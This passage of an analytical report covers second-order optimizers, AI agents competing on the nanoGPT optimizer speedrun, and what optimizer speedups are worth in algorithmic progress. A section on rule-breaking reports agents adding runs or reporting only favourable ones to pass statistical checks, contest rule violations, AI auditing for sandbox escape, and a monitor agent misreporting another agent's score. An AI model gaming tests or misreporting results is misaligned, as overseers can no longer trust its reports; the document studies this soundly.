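A developer who trains at the critical batch size to finish sooner would save about 40% of the tokens, and therefore of the compute, but one who can wait and use small batches would save almost nothing. Under these assumptions, the number of steps could fall by at most a factor of 5.4, and the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss would not change.

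Large training runs are probably closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. Gauss-Newton's advantage appeared when a run on 3 billion tokens had fewer than about 750 steps, whereas Kimi K2's pretraining took about 230,000 steps. Its developers would have needed vastly larger batches and far more chips to reach a comparable regime, although the boundary may well be different for a trillion-parameter model.

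### Whether the result is an upper bound

A better method could go below 54 steps, although Abreu and colleagues describe their result as a practical limit. Their inner solver only approximates the minimum of Q. Muon noticeably outperformed AdamW as the inner optimizer, and results also improved when each inner run started from the point the previous run had reached before the line search shortened the move. Neither the optimizer nor the starting point would matter if the inner solver minimized each quadratic exactly, so solving them more thoroughly might reduce the number of steps further.

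The straight-line approximation itself sets a harder limit. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), partly the same group, measured how long the approximation stays accurate. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens and saved a copy after every tenth of the run. From each copy, they continued training with Adam on the Gauss-Newton quadratic and compared the fall in loss with that of the real run. The table shows for how long the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10%, using batches of about one million tokens. The experiment could not measure beyond the next 10% of the run.

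| Progress when the approximation starts | Share of the run it predicts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10% |

One Gauss-Newton step with a batch of 120 million tokens covers 4% of a 3-billion-token run. For more than half of the run, each step therefore goes well beyond the range where the quadratic approximation is accurate, which is consistent with the method needing a line search. More precise curvature would not fix this. Going far below 54 steps may require a method that also accounts for how the model's response changes during each step.

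G⁻¹ may also be the wrong preconditioner. Adam and Shampoo divide by the root of their gradient statistics, so they enlarge steps in flat directions less than G⁻¹ does. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared low-compute versions of the two approaches that keep one scale per weight. According to Kakade, who worked on both studies, each approach works better in some regimes, depending on its coordinates and the gradient noise. Best McKay and colleagues also tested another candidate that Abreu and colleagues did not try, JᵀJ alone, which leaves out H_z.

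Exact curvature has performed poorly in some other settings. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* describes a class of networks for which the exact Gauss-Newton update is practical to compute. With small batches, training with this update soon stopped making progress, even on the training data. Those networks are not language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that more accurate curvature is always better.

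Nobody has repeated the experiment on a large model. The ratio of 5.4 comes from one model size, one target loss and one run per method. The method is so computationally demanding that testing it at even a billion parameters would be difficult.

### Cheaper approximations from 2026

Follow-up work has tried to bring some of this curvature into Muon at a low cost. One example's gradient for a layer is δxᵀ, with x the layer's input and δ the loss's sensitivity to its output. The layer's block of curvature depends on averages of products of xxᵀ and δδᵀ. An older method called K-FAC averages the two separately:

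E[xxᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ] ≈ E[xxᵀ] ⊗ E[δδᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation ignores any link between a layer's inputs and its errors, but it replaces one enormous matrix with two small ones.

*The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) uses only the input matrix, E[xxᵀ], and multiplies Muon's momentum by its inverse before the Newton-Schulz iterations. In an early configuration of the public contest to train a small GPT-2 model quickly, this method reached the same loss as Muon in 6% fewer steps. Each step took 1.8% longer, so wall-clock time fell by about 4%.

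*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) uses both matrices. Its optimizer, Go-Muon, multiplies the momentum on each side by an inverse fourth root, sets all singular values to 1, then applies the same two roots again. It recomputes the matrices every four steps instead of every step, which cut the average step time by about 20%. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, Go-Muon's training loss averaged 0.38% below Muon's over three parts of the run. On an even smaller collection of Shakespeare's writing, it was 3.7% lower. These models predicted single characters, so the differences do not translate into a speedup for large language models.

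Both gains are far smaller than a fivefold reduction in steps. But neither optimizer was tested with batches of tens of millions of tokens, where Gauss-Newton had its large advantage, so these results don't show how much of that advantage an approximation that needs little compute could recover.

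## AI agents competing to improve an optimizer

The nanoGPT speedrun is the public contest that made Muon known and in which Newton-Muon needed 6% fewer steps. Since 2025, researchers have also used it to test AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments on their own. The contest has a simple score and a long history of human results for comparison. But the model trained in it is tiny, so a recipe that wins there may not help in a large training run.

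### The speedrun and its optimizer track

In the main track, contestants train a model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. They started in May 2024 from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train. Contestants may change the network, the optimizer, the number formats and the low-level code, but not the data.

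Keller Jordan, who started the contest, later added an optimizer track. It fixes the model and data, and contestants can change only the optimizer, learning rate schedule, weight decay, initial weights and a few related settings. The recipe that reaches a loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps wins, however long each step takes. Every step uses 524,288 tokens, so reducing the number of steps reduces the number of tokens by the same proportion.

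On this track, AdamW took 5,625 steps and Muon with weight decay took 3,325. A run of 3,325 steps trains on 1.7 billion tokens, or about 14 per parameter, which is 0.7 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### How the main track became 31 times faster

In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a classification of the main track's first 77 records. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, a 31× speedup. A researcher sorted them by the depth of the idea behind each one, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. "Shallow" changes include upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting. "Moderate" ones need expertise, such as a schedule that enlarges the batch in stages. "Deep" ideas are new or far from obvious, and a "breakthrough" is new research that others adopt widely, such as Muon.

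Shallow and moderate ideas together account for about 21× of the 31×. Speedups multiply, so deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR also sorted the records by origin. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6×. The categories rest on one person's judgement, and the list of records leaves out every idea that failed. Still, the totals suggest that an agent could make a lot of progress on this kind of task without inventing anything.

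The official history credits four of the 77 records to an AI agent working with a human. Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) lists the training time before and after each record since January 2025, which shows how much each agent contributed.

| Agent | Change | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better division of work among GPUs, adjusted connections between layers | 159.4 s | 157.5 s |
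| Locus | Faster GPU code for the loss | 106.9 s | 105.9 s |
| Aster | Better memory access in GPU code | 92.1 s | 91.7 s |
| Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter texts at first | 91.0 s | 89.8 s |

Together, the four records saved about 4% of the training time. None introduced a new optimizer. Station also found that the compiled code ignored one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but notes that recent human records look similar. Nobody has disclosed how much computation the agents used or how many attempts failed.

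Changes to the optimizer have also become a small part of progress on the main track. Judging by the titles in Brunborg's list, six records since January 2025 changed only Muon's update, its settings or the weight decay. Together they cut training time by less than 5%. Other records combined optimizer changes with unrelated ones, so the optimizer's true share is probably larger.

On 28 October 2026, Brunborg set the newest record, cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds with a method that has little to do with optimizers. While the GPUs train the model, the CPUs build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This sharply lowers the loss on quotations and stock phrases, which a small model could not otherwise memorise. A main-track time now depends heavily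 on such lookups, which the optimizer track rules out by keeping the model fixed.

### Two agents in May 2026

Early agents struggled with the speedrun. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), gave agents the code of one main-track record and asked them to match the next. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average.

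A year later, agents set records on the optimizer track. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which two agents worked on the task: Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Their roughly 10,000 training runs used about 14,000 GPU-hours on H200 chips. Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training AI models, ran the experiment in four stages.

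| Stage | Starting point | Claude's best | Codex's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Muon at 3,500 steps | 3,100 | 3,296, then 3,205 after the agents exchanged notes |
| Novel ideas only | Every idea must pass a novelty check | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second run | Both agents' earlier work | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third run | Earlier work and the latest human records | 2,930 | 2,950 |

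Claude's 2,930 steps beat the human record of 2,990, a speedup of 1.02×. Measured from the 3,500-step starting point, its speedup was 1.19×, but much of that came from methods that people published during the contest. Human contestants had overtaken both agents by the third run, but the agents regained the lead by building on the new human records.

The novelty stage is the clearest evidence of how much the agents depended on those records. Both produced many ideas that passed the check but could not make any of them work. This shows a weakness of these two agents under these rules, but one stage of one experiment can't establish that they could never invent an optimizer.

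The agents also needed supervision. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to ask what an agent was doing. They also stepped in when an agent broke the contest's rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. Early on, they had to explain that the goal was to keep beating each new record, although this was already in the written instructions. Claude repeatedly said it had run out of options and waited for a reply, which left it idle for about 22 hours of the first run. Codex almost never stopped, but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

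Some of the lost time came from poor research judgement. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they did not always retune the learning rate first, so they may have abandoned good methods too early. Prime Intellect gives Shampoo and SOAP in the first run as an example. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had decayed, although the ranking of optimizers can change in that last phase. Both agents kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Thoroughly testing which components could be removed from Claude's final recipe saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

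Codex was also slow to connect related ideas. NorMuon rescales the rows of Muon's update after the Newton-Schulz iterations, while MuonEq rescales the momentum before them. Codex first ran MuonEq about 74 hours after NorMuon. Neither agent reliably checked for new public submissions during a run. Claude found Contra-Muon, a variant that became central to its best recipe, only because a restart made it download the latest submissions.

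### Eighteen models in August 2026

The agents in the May experiment could read other people's solutions, so it could not show how much they would achieve alone. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports 153 runs with 18 models that did not have this help. Each run used a machine with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agent received the training code, a rulebook and an instruction to keep lowering the number of steps. It knew that a better method existed, but had to find one itself.

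The starting recipe was a tuned version of Muon. The contest's maintainers had accepted it at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass the benchmark's stricter test. The best human result at the time was a claimed 2,600 steps, which the maintainers had not yet accepted.

The next table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The speedup is 3,290 divided by the agent's lowest step count, and the last column is the share of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 that the agent closed.

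| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Days | Speedup | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 1.21× | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 1.13× | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 1.12× | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 1.09× | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 1.08× | 35.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 1.05× | 24.6% |
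| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 | 1.03× | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 1.02× | 8.1% |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, saved 564 steps. The human recipe reportedly saved 690, cutting the total from 3,290 to 2,600, a 1.27× speedup. Based on that unconfirmed figure, Fable closed 81.7% of the gap. If the human recipe also needed 40 extra steps to pass the stricter test, Fable would have closed 87%.

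These speedups come on top of Muon's own advantage over AdamW. AdamW took 5,625 steps on the same track, about 2.1 times as many as Fable's recipe and about 2.2 times as many as the claimed human result.

Fable saved 280 steps in the first 24 hours, then took about another week to save 284 more. It used at most 1,700 GPU-hours in total, far fewer than the 14,000 that the two agents used in May.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. In May, with access to human records and far more computation, it reached 2,950 steps. In August, it stopped at 3,234 steps after about a day. The budgets differed too much to show how much internet access helped, but the result fits the other evidence that GPT-5.5 relied on human ideas. Fable, by contrast, got well below 2,950 steps without seeing any new submissions during its run.

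The ranking is only approximate. Two runs with the same model and software differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, more than Fable's lead over Opus 5 at that point. The researchers usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the final numbers show a model's best performance rather than its average. The models also ran for different lengths of time, but Fable and Opus 5 still led when the researchers compared the best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text.

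### What separated strong agents from weak ones

Almost all the models found similar ideas. The stronger ones ran better experiments, above all because they took account of noise.

The benchmark's own test gives an idea of how large the noise is. An agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and other chance elements of a run. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, a margin of 0.00141 under the target. A recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. If losses follow a bell curve, the margin must be about 3.1 times the standard error of an eight-run average. Single runs would then have a standard deviation of

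(0.00141 / 3.1) × √8 ≈ 0.0013

By the rule that 1% of loss is equivalent to about 20% of compute, the noise of 0.0013 in loss corresponds to about 26 steps. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 37 steps, so an agent that compares two recipes once on different seeds will often miss a real gain of 25 steps or see one that does not exist. Testing each recipe on three seeds reduces the standard deviation to about 21 steps, and testing on eight reduces it to about 13.

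The rulebook's estimate of the noise was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Two recipes tested on the same seed share much of the same noise, which largely cancels when the agent subtracts one loss from the other. Several agents rebuilt their whole testing procedure around same-seed comparisons so that they could detect small gains without extra compute.

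Weaker agents often gave up on a whole group of methods after a single bad run. Some treated their own programming errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5, for instance, abandoned row normalisation twice because of mistakes in how it scaled the update.

Even a strong agent could be misled this way. Kimi K3's first version of SOAP ended at a loss of 4.79. The agent built a small artificial problem, saw that SOAP's update was almost at right angles to the gradient, and traced the fault to how its code carried over the averages of squared gradients when the axes rotated. Fixing this lowered the loss to 3.57, but Kimi K3 then rejected SOAP because a version of Muon reached 3.31. In the Stanford benchmark, SOAP and Muon differed by only 0.023 on a model of similar size, so the remaining gap probably came from another error or from poor settings. Claude's record recipe from May even used SOAP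 for some layers.

The best agents revisited old results when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning Adam's β₂ after other parts of the recipe changed. When Fable could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested changes in pairs and found some that helped together, though each made things worse alone. One late re-test saved 31 steps.

They also removed parts that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record because a new form of normalisation had made them useless. The agents in May had removed parts mainly in dedicated pruning rounds, which made up about 5% of their runs. In August, the strongest agents checked after every addition which components still mattered.

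### Known ideas in new combinations

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning recipes combined better preconditioning, limits on the size of weights and updates, a learning rate that stayed high for longer, and weight averaging near the end of training. Researchers had already published similar techniques.

In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about Prime Intellect's work on both experiments, Bakouch (2026) described the same pattern. The agents improved existing methods a little or combined several papers, but did not come up with a new optimizer or mechanism. In a few trials, agents with a tool for searching papers were slightly less creative than those without it.

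It is unclear whether the lack of new ideas comes from the models or from the task. The benchmark rewards any saving, and adjusting a known method is a safer way to save 20 steps than developing a new one. Human contestants faced the same incentive, and most of their speedup on the main track also came from existing ideas.

Li, Feng and colleagues, in *OPTScientist* (2026), used a more structured search to produce a named optimizer, though from familiar parts. Their agents wrote optimizers in a small programming language whose building blocks include momentum, row normalisation and Muon's matrix operation. One agent proposes a hypothesis, a second turns it into several programs, a third tests them and a fourth reviews the results. A compiler rejects invalid programs before training. If the search gets stuck, the system can combine existing building blocks into a new one.

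The best result, RS-MR, changes Muon in three ways:

1. It scales the rows of the momentum to the same size before setting the singular values to 1.
2. It shrinks the whole update when the momentum is large.
3. It weakens blocks of the update that disagree with the current gradient or have been unreliable in the past.

The first change resembles MuonEq, and the third resembles Cautious AdamW's rule for skipping weights.

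Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The model reached a loss of 0.7984 bits per byte of text with RS-MR, compared with 0.8029 with Muon. This 0.57% difference corresponds to about 11% of compute by the usual rule. RS-MR was ahead at every check during the run and used less than 0.5% more optimizer memory than Muon.

The evidence for this gain is weak. The run used 3.15 billion tokens, about 3 tokens per parameter, which is far below the Chinchilla ratio. AdamW ended at 0.8984, so far behind that the same rule would give Muon a speedup of more than 9×. The rule is unreliable for a gap this large and a run this short, but 9× is still far above the 1.1× to 2× that careful comparisons usually find, so AdamW's settings were probably poor. Muon's settings may not have been the best either, and a modest tuning error there would be enough to produce an apparent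 gain of 11%.

OpenAI saw a similar preference for small improvements in a contest where people and agents worked together. In Parameter Golf, participants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best language model that would fit into 16 megabytes, including its training code. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents. Many submissions made small changes to the leading entries at the time. The contest also produced some creative work, including new ways to represent text, but the report does not separate the agents' ideas from those of their users.

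This also makes the "human" record on the optimizer track harder to interpret. If contestants there use agents as widely as in Parameter Golf, AI may have contributed to the claimed 2,600-step result.

### Rule-breaking and lucky results

An agent's score is unreliable if the agent can influence the test. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect had seen models exploit the number of repeated runs to pass the statistical check. An agent can add runs until the average happens to fall below the threshold, or report only the favourable ones, and so claim a false record with a lucky recipe.

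The August benchmark therefore fixed the number of runs and the seeds, and used a checking program that the agents could not change. A separate AI system audited every run once an hour. After hundreds of audit reports showed no sign of cheating or attempts to escape the restricted environment, the researchers switched the auditor off and checked the results themselves. These controls make the scores more trustworthy than those from an open-ended set-up.

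Fixed seeds do not completely remove luck. An agent that tries 100 recipes whose true average is exactly 3.28 has about a 10% chance of at least one passing. It can also adapt its recipe to the eight seeds. The resulting error is probably small compared with Fable's 564 steps, but could matter for savings of ten or twenty steps. Rerunning each final recipe on new seeds would show whether luck affected its result.

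Parameter Golf had more trouble with invalid results. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its method and built on it. At times the organisers received hundreds of submissions a day, too many to inspect by hand, so they built an AI tool that flagged suspicious ones for human review. OpenAI independently reproduced every record on the main leaderboard, so those results are less likely to be invalid.

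Agents can also misreport results without breaking the contest's rules. In May, a monitoring agent based on Claude reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had a run at 2,949. The monitor had counted only officially saved runs for Codex but had included unsaved ones for Claude. The error was visible in the training logs, but a developer who relied on the summary would have thought Codex was far behind.

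### What could carry over to large models

Fable's 1.21× speedup is measured in steps and tokens, not time. Agents on the optimizer track can add matrix calculations that might take too much compute for a developer to use. If Fable's recipe made each step take 21% longer, it would save no time.

The recipes also closely fit this contest, which counts only the steps taken to reach the target. The best recipes from May used learning rate schedules that extended past that point. One schedule was 3,050 steps long, but the model reached the target at about step 2,920. A developer who wants the lowest loss for a given budget would normally complete the schedule and might prefer different settings.

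*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence on how well such recipes work under other conditions. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 watch a training run and rewrite the optimizer's code as the run progressed. They used the optimizer track's model, but with batches a quarter of the usual size or with text in Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz. In every case, the agent matched or beat the best of five leaderboard recipes. Those recipes, which people had tuned for English text and a single batch size, were therefore not clearly the best choice after even a modest change.

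Ordinary tuning can explain part of that advantage. In another test, on text in Amharic, the standard recipe scored 83.48 bits per sentence and the agent lowered this to 81.11. A search over learning rates with a fixed optimizer did better, at 80.89. Starting from those settings, the agent reached 80.73. The learning rate search alone gave 94% of the total improvement. An agent that adjusts the optimizer during training may still be useful when a developer can do only one run, the situation Bai and colleagues had in mind.

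Many of the answers may also be in the models' training data. METR distinguishes direct contamination, when the data include the contest's own code, from indirect contamination, when they include papers with the same ideas. Removing internet access prevents neither. The August models also had different knowledge cutoffs, so newer ones could have been trained on more recent research. Contamination matters less if the aim is to get a faster optimizer from known ideas, but it makes the benchmark a poor test of whether an agent could have discovered those ideas itself.

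The largest uncertainty is whether the results would hold for larger models. The model has 124 million parameters and was trained below the Chinchilla ratio, close to the conditions in which matrix-based optimizers had their biggest lead in the Stanford benchmark. Bakouch notes that many people in the speedrun community think methods from the speedrun often fail at large scale, and proposes testing promising ones on bigger models as part of the search. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that these methods would scale or that developers would use them in real training.

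Muon shows that a method from the contest can transfer. It appeared in the third record on the main track, and Moonshot later used it for Kimi K2. Hyperball, which people also used in entries to the optimizer track, has had more limited testing, but it helped Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. Both were simple rules that humans devised and other researchers could test separately. The agents' best recipes combine many small adjustments, and each would need its own test on larger models before a developer could count on the full 1.21×.

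## What an optimizer gain is worth in months of AI progress

Training methods and data keep improving even if the optimizer stays the same, so the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls over time. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. One way to judge a 1.4× speedup from an optimizer is to ask how long the field as a whole usually takes to make the same gain.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, t years of progress give a total gain of gᵗ. A one-off speedup s is therefore worth

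t = ln s / ln g

years. With g = 3, a 1.1× speedup is worth about one month of algorithmic progress, 1.4× is worth 3.7 months and 2× is worth 7.6 months. Claude Fable 5's 1.21× on the optimizer speedrun would be worth about two months if it carried over to large models.

Developers also keep buying more chips, so the speedup brings a given capability forward by less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1× a year. If compute grows at that rate while algorithms improve 3× a year, a 1.4× speedup makes the capability arrive ln 1.4 / (ln 3 + ln 4.1) years earlier, or about 1.6 months.

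### How fast algorithms and data improve

The value g = 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of hundreds of language models, and is very uncertain. In a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the estimate's 95% interval as 1.5× to 64× a year and compares the estimate with later ones, whose central values range from 3× to 20×.

These estimates come from two kinds of analysis. The simpler one picks a capability level and tracks the least compute needed to reach it over time. Few models have both a known training budget and comparable test scores, so a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹² (about 240 million) in a year.

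The other kind fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date together. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good methods and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this false assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho's own best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, is now about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At the low end, METR cites two analyses that both find the computation needed to match the original 2019 GPT-2 has fallen by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year. The table shows what a speedup is worth at a low, a middle and a high rate.

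| Speedup | g = 1.65 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 2.3 months | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |
| 1.21× | 4.6 months | 2.1 months | 1.0 month |
| 1.4× | 8.1 months | 3.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 2× | 16.6 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |

For a 1.4× speedup, the uncertainty about g matters about as much as the uncertainty about the optimizer. The low rate is for a very small model, and the high one includes gains from better data and post-training, so neither directly measures progress in pretraining large models.

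### How much of a developer's compute is affected

Pretraining is only part of what developers do with their chips. They also run experiments, train models with reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results) and serve customers. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only a share p of the work becomes s times as fast:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

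If pretraining takes half of the compute, a 1.4× speedup there gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.4) = 1.17× overall. The last column of the next table assumes that g = 3 and that the developer uses the savings to expand all its activities equally.

| Share of compute affected | Overall speedup from 1.4× | Overall speedup from 2× | Worth of the 1.4× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03× | 1.05× | 0.3 months |
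| 25% | 1.08× | 1.14× | 0.8 months |
| 50% | 1.17× | 1.33× | 1.7 months |
| 75% | 1.27× | 1.60× | 2.6 months |
| 100% | 1.40× | 2.00× | 3.7 months |

A developer could instead put all the savings back into pretraining. The pretrained model would get the full benefit of 1.4× as much compute, but reinforcement learning and experiments would get no more than before.

The final training runs of released models use a small share of developers' research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, it estimates 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai), mostly for 2025 models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A 1.4× optimizer that sped up only the final runs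 would give an overall research and development gain of between 1.03× and 1.07×.

The true gain should be larger, because many of the experiments also involve pretraining a model. The final runs also probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, since experiments leave chips idle more often. But the final runs include post-training, where the optimizer may not help. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of video models, MiniMax's share is about 12%.

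Serving customers also uses compute, which further reduces the share that a better optimizer affects. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models, a split of about 60 to 40. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also concludes that most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training. If half of the 60% was pretraining of some kind, a 1.4× optimizer would have been worth about 1.09× across all of the company's compute. This calculation doesn't count the savings if a developer could use the better optimizer to train a smaller model to the same quality, which would cost less to serve.

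Developers do not publish how they divide training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the balance can shift a lot. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, its flagship models improved only through post-training and more reinforcement learning. A better pretraining optimizer would not have improved those releases unless OpenAI had used it to train a new base model.

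The comparisons by Wen, Qiu, NVIDIA and their colleagues measured pretraining, so the speedups they found for Muon and SOAP can't be assumed to hold for reinforcement learning. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which a better optimizer doesn't make faster. It could still save compute if the model needed fewer updates, and therefore fewer attempts, to reach the same score. Moonshot's fine-tuning results are another reason for caution, because Muon did worse than Adam on a model that another developer had already trained.

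### What has driven algorithmic progress

Gundlach and colleagues tried to break past progress down into the contributions of individual changes. They changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Replacing SGD with AdamW gave a speedup of 1.67×. A better placement of the normalisation layers gave 1.87×, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and the choice of learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

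Four changes that together turn an early transformer into a modern one gave a combined gain of only 1.33×, although multiplying their individual gains would suggest 3.55×. A speedup measured for an optimizer alone may therefore shrink when a developer combines it with other new methods.

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They then extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023:

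| Source of progress, 2012–2023 | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7× |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** |

Speedups multiply, so each one's share of the total is measured by its logarithm. By that measure, the two changes that depend on scale, transformers and the Chinchilla balance, make up 88% of the total. A 1.67× speedup, which is AdamW's advantage over SGD, would be about 6% of the total, and a 1.4× speedup would be about 4%.

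The main objection is that the estimate extrapolates far beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than about 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude below that budget. Changing the gap between the two fitted slopes by 25% moves the total from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×, even if the curves still match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap.

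In a modern run with batches of millions of tokens, AdamW's advantage over SGD would probably be much greater than 1.67×. Gundlach and colleagues measured that figure with batches of only about 8,000 tokens, where SGD does unusually well. They could hardly get SGD to work on larger models with batches more than twice that size. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD falls further behind as batches grow.

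The reconstruction also leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. At 10× a year, efficiency would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks are fairly similar. Ho draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which points to the shift from raw web text to heavily filtered and synthetic data. Developers now spend billions of dollars a year on data.

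Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can make such gains large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself, and copying a larger model does not by itself improve the best models. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so data may not explain all of the progress.

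Filtering may also matter less for the largest models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large enough ones.

Data and optimizer gains are hard to compare directly because researchers measure them differently. Optimizer studies measure the loss on a fixed set of text. Gains from better data show up mostly in tests of knowledge and reasoning, because changing the training text can improve those scores without lowering the loss on other text.

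Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tries to isolate gains from the core learning method, which includes the network's design, the optimizer and the way text is split into tokens. Byrnes estimates that all such improvements since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training data, combine to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. The estimate includes up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for methods they left out.

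At 30% a year, a 1.4× optimizer is worth about 15 months of progress in core learning methods. It can be a major advance for that field and still save only a few months of overall AI progress, because most overall progress comes from other sources.

Byrnes checked the estimate against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's test scores for $73 instead of about $43,000. That 600-fold drop in cost could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from more efficient code and 8× from better data. But Byrnes chose these factors to show the estimate was plausible and did not measure them separately.

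Byrnes's estimate is also not independent of Gundlach and colleagues' study, and several of its factors are guesses. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, raised the total from 3–5× to 10× after readers' comments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put progress at about 4× a year in 2025. Byrnes suspects that this figure double-counts some hardware gains, for example when engineers restore efficiency lost in moving to a larger cluster. But Amodei can see unpublished methods that Byrnes cannot, which may partly explain their disagreement.

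### Why a gain that grows with scale is worth more

A constant speedup gives a developer a fixed lead. At g = 3, an optimizer that is always 1.4 times as fast puts the developer 3.7 months ahead, however large the models become. A speedup that grows with compute adds to the lead every time the developer trains a larger model.

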